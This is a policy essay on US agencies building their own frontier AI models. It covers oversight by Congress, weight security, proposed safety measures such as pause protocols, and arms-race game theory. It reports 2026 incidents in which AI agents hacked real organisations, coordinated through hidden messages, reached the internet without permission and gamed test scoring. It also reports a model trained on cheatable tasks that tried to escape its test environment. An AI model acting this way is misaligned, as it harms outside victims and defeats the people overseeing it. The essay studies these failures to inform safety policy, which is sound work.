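On 4 October the president put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. The force was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton's new role covers domestic technology and economic policy. He still coordinates the agencies most likely to want a secret model.

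Several of his colleagues have similar conflicts. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as one of three vice chairs, and Hegseth as a member. Both took part in the campaign against Anthropic, and they would make recommendations about the company's safety duties while their department buys from its competitors.

The Force must report to the president within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October. Its reported charter covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.

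Clayton favours making companies report. Speaking of AI that breaks into websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. None of the published accounts suggests that a government laboratory would have the same duty. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that at its first meeting the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. The president's science council will also study AI risks with outside experts, and it could include agency models if asked.

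The Justice Department has its own task force, announced on 5 November, which deals with the Force on the department's behalf. It has also taken over the work of a task force that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. A federal agency that misused its own model would not fit easily into any of these categories.

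One advantage of Clayton's two jobs could be that he can see classified programmes and give their managers orders, which a Commerce Department official cannot do. If he wanted every intelligence agency to report serious failures of its models to an outside team of cleared testers, he could arrange much of this without waiting for Congress.

### Accountability through elections and Congress

Defenders of government development can fairly say that agencies answer to the public in ways that companies do not. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but generally not searches by private firms. Congress can refuse to fund an agency's laboratory, and the Senate confirms its leaders. The intelligence committees have a legal right to know about secret programmes, whereas Wiblin's list suggests that Congress doesn't know what OpenAI is training today.

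These advantages depend on someone outside the programme knowing about it and being willing to act. Voters can't punish a president for a model they have never heard of. The chain of command is also better at catching a disobedient subordinate than an improper order from the top. Lederman told the panel on Deeks's book that intelligence staff now have to give the president the intelligence he wants "or be fired". If he is right, their formal duty to obey the law gives the public less protection than it used to.

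Congress is the overseer that the president cannot dismiss, and Democrats are about to take control of it. By Wiblin's count, they won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they will lead the committees that oversee the agencies, and they have a political motive to investigate because the president is a Republican. Some have already criticised the Super Intelligence Force. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

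New laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin therefore recommends attaching AI measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and suggests proper funding for CAISI as an obvious first demand. The same bill could require agencies to give notice before starting a large training run and to have the model independently tested before deploying it. Agencies would resist the test if it slowed them down during a war, so Congress would probably have to allow emergency exceptions and monitor how often agencies used them.

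If a committee discovered something alarming in secret, Senate rules would allow the full Senate to vote to publish the classified information over the president's objection, though it has never done so. The committees could begin oversight without any new law by asking for NSPM-11's classified annex and governance policy, and by sending GAO auditors to find out which models the agencies have already trained.

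## Whether a secret developer would be a safe one

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, which neither company had intended. Both companies later published long accounts of what went wrong. These accounts show how developers who can speak openly respond to a serious accident, and make it easier to judge how much of that response an agency working in secret could manage.

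### The accidents of 2026

The main facts come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Three other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
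| What happened | Hundreds of agents in a hacking test attacked a real company and took credentials and some private data | An agent researching medical spending got into a government statistics site and read non-public files | Three Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests |
| When | 10–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old records | Anthropic, on 23–24 July, in a review of old records |
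| Time before the developer told the victim | About 10 days | 83 days | Up to three months |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, a security firm and independent researchers | OpenAI, Australian agencies and a parliamentary committee | Anthropic and its testing contractor, with an outside review planned |
| What the developer paused | Some training of its newest models, including its largest planned run | No separate pause reported | Hacking tests, and some higher-risk training for several weeks |

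Only Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the attack. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates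 that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the breach by emailing an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had asked for.

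Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 old test runs only because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, and it had found all three incidents by the following day. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

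OpenAI let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They focused on one week in July. They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and the company could remove non-public information from the report.

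OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for answers to their test questions, but even after this short visit, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference affects which part of the training to fix. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, which it says could take weeks or months.

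### What would survive classification

No security agency is publicly known to have had an accident like this with its own model, so we can only infer how an agency would behave from its rules and habits. The nearest public case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian government body. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But the institute publishes much of its work, and it is not an intelligence agency, so we can infer little about GCHQ from its openness.

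Secrecy would not stop an agency from monitoring its own AI agents. A victim could still notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but would be much less likely to learn who was behind it. Agencies that break into foreign computers take care to hide where their attacks come from, and an AI agent might use the same tools. A company that found such an intruder could reasonably conclude that Russia or China had attacked it, and officials who didn't know about the secret model might think so too.

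An agency could warn a victim without explaining how it knew, as the NSA apparently did with Microsoft after losing its hacking tools. The warning might reach a close ally faster than OpenAI's did, because the NSA works with its Australian counterpart every day and would not need a public inbox. A country that was not an ally would probably hear nothing. The Australian parliament published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, but similar messages between two intelligence services would stay secret for decades.

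Secrecy would do the most harm by limiting what other developers learn from accidents. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find breaches that it had missed for up to three months, and Anthropic then asked other laboratories to run similar checks. If OpenAI's model had been classified, Anthropic might still not know about its own breaches. A secret programme could warn cleared staff at the companies, but someone would first have to decide that an embarrassing and possibly illegal accident was worth sharing.

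Outside investigation could survive in a weaker form. An agency could give three experts security clearances and access to every transcript, perhaps more than OpenAI gave. They would report to the agency's head or a congressional committee. OpenAI also had the right to redact, but Wijk and colleagues could say publicly whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Investigators of a classified model might not be allowed to disclose that they had investigated it.

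### Keeping the weights safe

A developer also has to prevent its model from being stolen. The usual standard for this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. It sets out five security levels, each of which should probably stop a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
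| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND's researchers thought level 5 was not yet achievable and that a company would need years and the help of security agencies to reach it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this as one reason governments might want more control over AI development.

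Companies have improved since then. In 2025 Google DeepMind matched its own safety thresholds to RAND's levels, and Anthropic introduced protections mainly against non-state attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. No company appears to have publicly claimed to meet level 5.

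Restricting outbound traffic helps prevent theft because model weights are so large. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy that over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours. If the only outbound connection carried 100 kilobits per second, which is enough for the text that a few hundred users read, the copy would take about two years. Restricting traffic doesn't stop an employee who can connect a portable drive to the machines.

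Agencies are better prepared than companies for an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Their security vetting can continue for as long as someone holds a clearance, and they already run isolated networks in guarded buildings. They can also learn from their own spying that a foreign service is trying to recruit a particular engineer, which a company has almost no way to discover.

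Agencies can share some of these advantages with companies. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, recommends classified threat briefings for developers and security guidance from the NSA and FBI. NSPM-11 now orders help of this kind. Such help would narrow the gap between a company and an agency, although the company would still lack an agency's power to vet staff.

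The agencies' record is mixed. The same article mentions that Chinese hackers have broken into the State Department, and the NSA lost its hacking tools despite having every advantage listed here. An agency laboratory would probably start closer to level 4 than most companies do, though no public assessment of one exists.

RAND designed its levels to measure protection against theft, but in the accidents of 2026 the attackers were the developers' own models. In July, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Isolation helps against both theft and attacks by models. A model on a network with no route to the internet cannot break into Hugging Face, but it could still attack whatever else is on that network, which in an agency might include intelligence files.

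Isolation also slows research. AI researchers constantly install new software, and on a classified network someone has to inspect each package first. Even OpenAI, which wanted its test machines isolated, left a way to install software on them. An agency that allowed no such route would be safer, but its engineers might need weeks for a fix that takes a company an afternoon. Isolation would hinder outside testing even more. A company can give an evaluator in London access within a day, while an agency would have to get her a security clearance and fly her to the site, where she could not bring her own tools.

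### Safety research behind a fence

Most people who specialise in alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, are at companies, universities and non-profit groups. Pay, citizenship rules and security clearance make them as hard for a state laboratory to recruit as other AI researchers. Such a laboratory might employ a dozen alignment specialists, while Anthropic employs many more and hundreds of outsiders criticise the work it publishes.

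Outsiders can check a developer's safety research by repeating its experiments, as other developers can now do with one from August. Anthropic suspected that models learn to misbehave when they can cheat on their training tasks, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks and then put it in simulated situations. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would pass automated marking. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

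A secret laboratory could read and use such research, but it would publish little in return, and few people would check its findings. It might also have a reason to hide the most important ones. If NSA researchers found a fault that affects every large language model, they could warn American developers or keep it secret and use it to break into Chinese systems. The agency faced a similar choice in the 1970s over the secret attack that the DES cipher was built to resist.

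Developers that work openly can still miss serious problems. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal that its models had problems this severe. It had also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Anthropic has strong researchers and many critics, so an agency laboratory with fewer of both would probably make more of these mistakes, though this is a guess based on evidence about companies.

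OpenAI's failure in May is more worrying for agencies because it was a failure of communication between teams. Classified programmes limit such communication on purpose, as the Manhattan Project did at Oak Ridge. That protects secrets, but it makes it harder for an engineer who sees something odd in training to reach the colleague who would recognise it.

Staff at companies can also put public pressure on their employers. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a public letter this summer calling for a coordinated approach to the pace of AI development. People working on a classified model could not name it in such a letter or, if they resigned over it, explain why publicly.

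### Would an agency go more slowly?

An agency has no investors to satisfy or product launch to protect, so it might be more willing to stop when something looks wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a company that pauses may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and she notes that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival was outpacing it. A single government project could adopt one set of limits and keep to them.

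The companies did better in 2026 than this argument implies. OpenAI delayed important training at what it calls significant cost. In April, before it knew of any breach, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for faults. Commercial pressure still did some damage, since Anthropic says that by spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them.

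The advantage Hastings-Woodhouse describes depends on there being only one project. If the NSA started building frontier models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept building theirs, it would be one more competitor. It would have a reason to hurry, because it would have to explain to Congress why its expensive model was worse than the companies' models.

Agencies also face pressures that companies don't. When OpenAI pauses training, its customers keep using the old model. But an intelligence agency that paused work on a missile-finding model during a war would have to tell a commander that the better version was late because a researcher was worried about safety. Fear of a foreign rival can also make an agency reluctant to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German progress. A laboratory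 with no operational customers, such as one of the Energy Department's, could more easily delay a model than the NSA or the Pentagon could.

### Who decides what the model refuses

An agency would shape its model's behaviour with the same methods a company uses. It would begin with written rules for what the model should do, what it should refuse, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. For post-training, staff would turn these rules into example answers and a marking scheme for the model's own answers. Testers would look for cases where the rules fail, and the agency would then repeat the process.

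Suppose an analyst asks for everything the agency knows about an American journalist who has met a foreign spy. The request may be lawful only with an approval that the model cannot see. The agency could connect the model to its records of approvals, train it to ask for a reference number, or train it to take the analyst's word that the request was approved. The last option is the easiest to build, but the model would then provide no protection.

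Who scores the answers also matters, because if analysts do it, the model will learn what pleases analysts. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is a serious fault in a tool that is supposed to tell a president things he does not want to hear.

When a company builds the model and an agency uses it, a dispute over what the model should refuse to do involves two organisations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic left contract drafts, emails and two court cases. If one agency had built the model, used it and written the rules, the same dispute would have taken place in an internal meeting. A superior could overrule an engineer who wanted to keep the refusal, and the public would have no way to know that anything had changed.

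An agency that builds its own model would have some advantages. It could quickly fix refusals that make no sense, like the ones that annoyed the CDC, and nobody could blame a supplier for the model's mistakes. But the rules on what the model refuses would probably loosen over time. Analysts would complain when a refusal delayed their work, but nobody would speak up for a refusal that had prevented harm, so someone would need the job of defending the rules.

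An agency could split the work so that its lawyers and civil-liberties staff approve the model's rules, its engineers train the model, and testers from another agency check that it follows the rules. The agency could also publish most of the rules. Publishing a rule against spying on Americans for their politics, for example, would not help an enemy. Anthropic already publishes a constitution for Claude, and one goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to keep its models' behaviour in line with that constitution. Still, whoever controls the training can always remove a rule, which matters most if a leader wants to use the model to stay in power.

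Some agency models would be designed to refuse few requests. In every breach in the table, the models were running without the safeguards that protect the public versions. Companies run models this way temporarily, for testing, but an NSA model that breaks into foreign networks would run in a similar way every day. OpenAI found in a later test that the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. An agency could keep such controls and allow hacking only against approved targets. But it would then depend on the model to respect the list, and the models in the table were bad at staying within limits.

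### Seven proposed safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven measures to take if the US government brings all development of human-level AI into one project. She based them on interviews with experts and takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Nobody has tried the measures together, but several come from nuclear power, aviation and factories. Most would also suit a smaller agency laboratory.

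Her first measure, information escalation, would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the system that carries emergency intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and a colleague would speak for them to keep their names secret. An agency could adopt all this, and the NSA has run CRITIC before. An inspector general could verify compliance by comparing the laboratory's logs with the reports leaders received.

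She also wants stronger whistleblower protection, and suggests amending the Whistleblower Protection Act and a 2013 law on contractors. Unlike for the project she imagines, those changes would not be enough for an intelligence agency, because the first law does not cover CIA or NSA staff and the second exempts the intelligence agencies. Congress would also have to change the weaker rules that apply to those agencies, which the executive branch enforces itself.

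The pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once. A designated person who had no contact with the model would carry out the order, in case the model had learned to talk people out of such decisions. Whoever asked for the pause might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The team would also have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) before pretraining, post-training, using the model internally, or giving it new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a team that followed her rules would have to stop.

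An agency could easily adopt the emergency stop for training. OpenAI now has a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agency would find it much harder to let a junior engineer switch off a model that soldiers were using. An outside inspector could confirm from the site's electricity use that a training run had stopped, but would need technical help to judge a safety case.

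The proposed board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it the power to block a larger training run or a risky internal use. An agency could not create such a board by itself. The closest precedents are the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, which can only make recommendations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can make binding rules. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, a president could probably dismiss members who voted to block a project, so the board could restrain an agency that wanted to go too fast but not a determined president. Congressional committees could easily verify the board's votes.

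Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate teams for audit and risk monitoring. The audit team would check whether the project follows its own safety rules and whether those rules work, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage, but would have no part in deciding how to respond. She separates both teams from management because people who want to proceed tend to find the risk acceptable. An agency could set up both teams, but verifying the risk estimates would be almost impossible, since experts disagree enormously about these risks and there are no past catastrophes to check the estimates against.

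Intelligence agencies are well suited to her fifth measure, a division that tracks rivals' progress and plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, stolen weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The division must be separate from the builders, who could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. If the NSA built the model and also assessed China's, one director would be in charge of both jobs. Analysts at another agency, such as the State Department's intelligence bureau, could check the estimates.

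The verification project would develop ways to prove that a country is keeping to a treaty that limits AI, including controls inside the chips. It fits badly with a classified agency because rivals have to examine the methods before they can trust them. Their involvement also gives this measure the best verifiers of the seven. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the project in a national laboratory, outside the secret core, with lighter clearances and foreign partners. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions while they were still rivals.

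Her last measure is a plan for using AI to do the research, with limits on what AI systems may decide and how much they may speed up the work. She argues that if they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. An agency short of researchers would be strongly tempted to exceed these limits. An inspector could see from the computer logs how much of the work the AI had done, but would have to question the human reviewers to find out whether they had understood it.

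## Arms races, concentration of power and the alternatives

A government laboratory could adopt all seven of these measures and still be dangerous, because foreign rivals would react to it and its model would give great power to whoever controlled it. Nobody has run a national frontier AI project, so arguments about these two risks rely on theoretical models, scenarios and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

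### Calls for a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after, and claimed it would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). He expected the government to work with AI companies, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, rather than replace them.

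In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It specifically suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a priority claim on supplies. Both of the best-known proposals therefore relied on companies, rather than NSA or Pentagon staff, to do most of the building.

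Congress has not publicly funded such a programme. The Genesis Mission comes closest, but its stated aim is scientific research. But Aschenbrenner was right that people in power would raise the question. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current path.

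Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks nationalisation has already begun by quieter means, such as share purchases, subsidies and control over chips. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which received public support. Calling this nationalisation stretches the term a long way, because a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government a share of the profits but would not alone give an agency a copy of the weights or any control over training.

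### How a race erodes safety

Supporters of a single national project often argue that competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
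- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

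Suppose two laboratories compete without knowing how capable either of them is, and *µ* and *e* both equal 1. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Although it now risks a disaster if it wins, its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other laboratory has the same incentive, so both end up lowering their safety to 0.5, where either would do slightly worse by moving to 0.4 or 0.6. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, half what it was with full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

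In general, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that (or zero, if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*). Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about each other. With *µ* and *e* still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

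| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 75% | 80% |

These percentages illustrate how a merger might change the risk, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real laboratories. If two American companies and one Chinese company are racing, merging the American companies leaves two teams, and the risk in the top row falls from 67 to 50 per cent. Some risk remains because the Chinese company is still racing. If the NSA instead starts its own laboratory alongside the companies, it becomes a fourth team and the risk rises to 75 per cent.

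A merger could also make the remaining rivalry more bitter. The model assumes equal enmity between all teams, but two companies in San Francisco probably fear each other less than each fears the Chinese military. If three companies have an enmity of only 0.5, the risk is 33 per cent. If the merger turns a commercial race into a contest between governments and raises enmity to 1, the risk rises to 50 per cent, even with one team fewer. A merger from three teams to two reduces the risk only if enmity rises by less than half its original level.

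The strongest argument for merging depends on the merged team having a bigger lead. In the model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 means 40 per cent. If pooling chips and researchers produced a lead that large, the merged team could be more careful. But it would have to use its lead to improve safety rather than to get further ahead.

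The rival might also take more safety risks if it falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier actions. A game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the finding fits the example of the wartime physicists who hurried because they thought Germany was ahead.

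Researchers disagree about whether secrecy helps. Armstrong and colleagues found the least risk when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, but a working laboratory would learn a lot about its own AI model. They also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the same risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This setup resembles the AI industry more closely than a single race to a finish line does, because AI developers release one model after another and can watch each other.

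Speed also does harm that these formulas leave out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers can use each generation of AI to study how to make the next one safe. If the generations arrive twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with each one. A national project would therefore be safer than competing companies only if it went more slowly.

### Why rivals might attack the project

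An American AI project might have a serious competitor that knows about it and could stop it, which the Manhattan Project did not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any country making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it. Rivals would be at that country's mercy if the project succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if its owners lost control of the AI, so a rival government has a reason to act early in either case.

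A state trying to stop a rival's AI project could do anything from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could keep the peace if governments said clearly what they would retaliate against, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside them.

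A secret laboratory would undermine the last of these conditions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the standoff works only if security is good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and interfere with it. RAND's highest security level is almost the opposite, since it should stop even a leading state's best spies. If an agency reached that level, China could no longer monitor or sabotage the work covertly, and a frightened Chinese government would have only diplomacy and open attack left. Drones have already hit commercial data centres during the Iran war, so an attack on an agency's data centre is plausible.

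Katzke and Futerman describe the same dilemma. If foreign spies can get into the project, the rival keeps pace by stealing its work, and if they can't, the rival may attack before the project succeeds. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that the race would then be extremely dangerous. An American project could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or believed they could win. But if they didn't understand the stakes, there would be no need to race, and if they thought they could win, the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

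The remaining option is secrecy, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would work, because other governments could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. The Manhattan Project suggests that a rival might see the site but not learn its purpose, which would be more awkward. Satellites can show a new data centre with its own power station, but not whether an agency is using it to retrain an open-weight model to read intercepts or to attempt superintelligence. An agency with a modest programme might therefore alarm China as much as one with an ambitious programme, and it could not easily prove that its aims were modest.

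The danger is easy to exaggerate. An agency could soon hope, at most, to roughly match last year's ChatGPT, which would give nobody a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that private firms already finance several projects aimed at superintelligence, so the companies' data centres should also worry China. A foreign government that believed superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage would have reason to attack those data centres first. State ownership mainly removes doubt about who would use the model and for what.

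### Would countries hold back if they could?

Many supporters of a race accept that it is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. They usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma describes it better. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

- If both countries hold back, each gets 10.
- If both race, each gets 1.
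- If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Here each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. If it puts the chance that the other will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent), so it requires little trust.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The low value of 2 reflects the view that even the winner would face war, loss of control or tyranny at home. A president who thought those dangers small would choose a higher number and might well race.

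Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If inspections could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, the same reasoning would favour holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

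A secret agency laboratory makes this kind of trust harder to establish. Even if the president promised to hold back and every company stopped, China would have to wonder whether the NSA had stopped too. The United States would have the same suspicion about the Chinese army's laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is also likely to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

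### What a single project could do better

Supporters of a single government project have a good reply to some of these objections. A president could quickly order such a project to pause, whereas pausing frontier AI today would require the cooperation of several companies. The government would also have fewer copies of the weights to guard and fewer people to vet. Foreign inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and a treaty could list them.

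Hastings-Woodhouse says these advantages depend on how the project's leaders define success. She wants them to remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly, and to plan from the start how, if they succeeded, they would use their advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks they should turn to diplomacy.

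She also describes how the government might bring the country's frontier AI into one project without buying a single company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials. If he sent enough of the AI chips to the government's project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether he could do so without Congress or the courts is disputed.

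Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, rated a US national project against other paths:

| Path | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
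| Agreed international halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

They give the national project a low rating for misuse because they expect it to centralize safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models. Their institute believes that superintelligence built soon would probably lead to human extinction, which helps explain why they prefer a halt. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control would lower several of the ratings in the first column, though not those for war and lock-in, and the national project would then compare better with light regulation.

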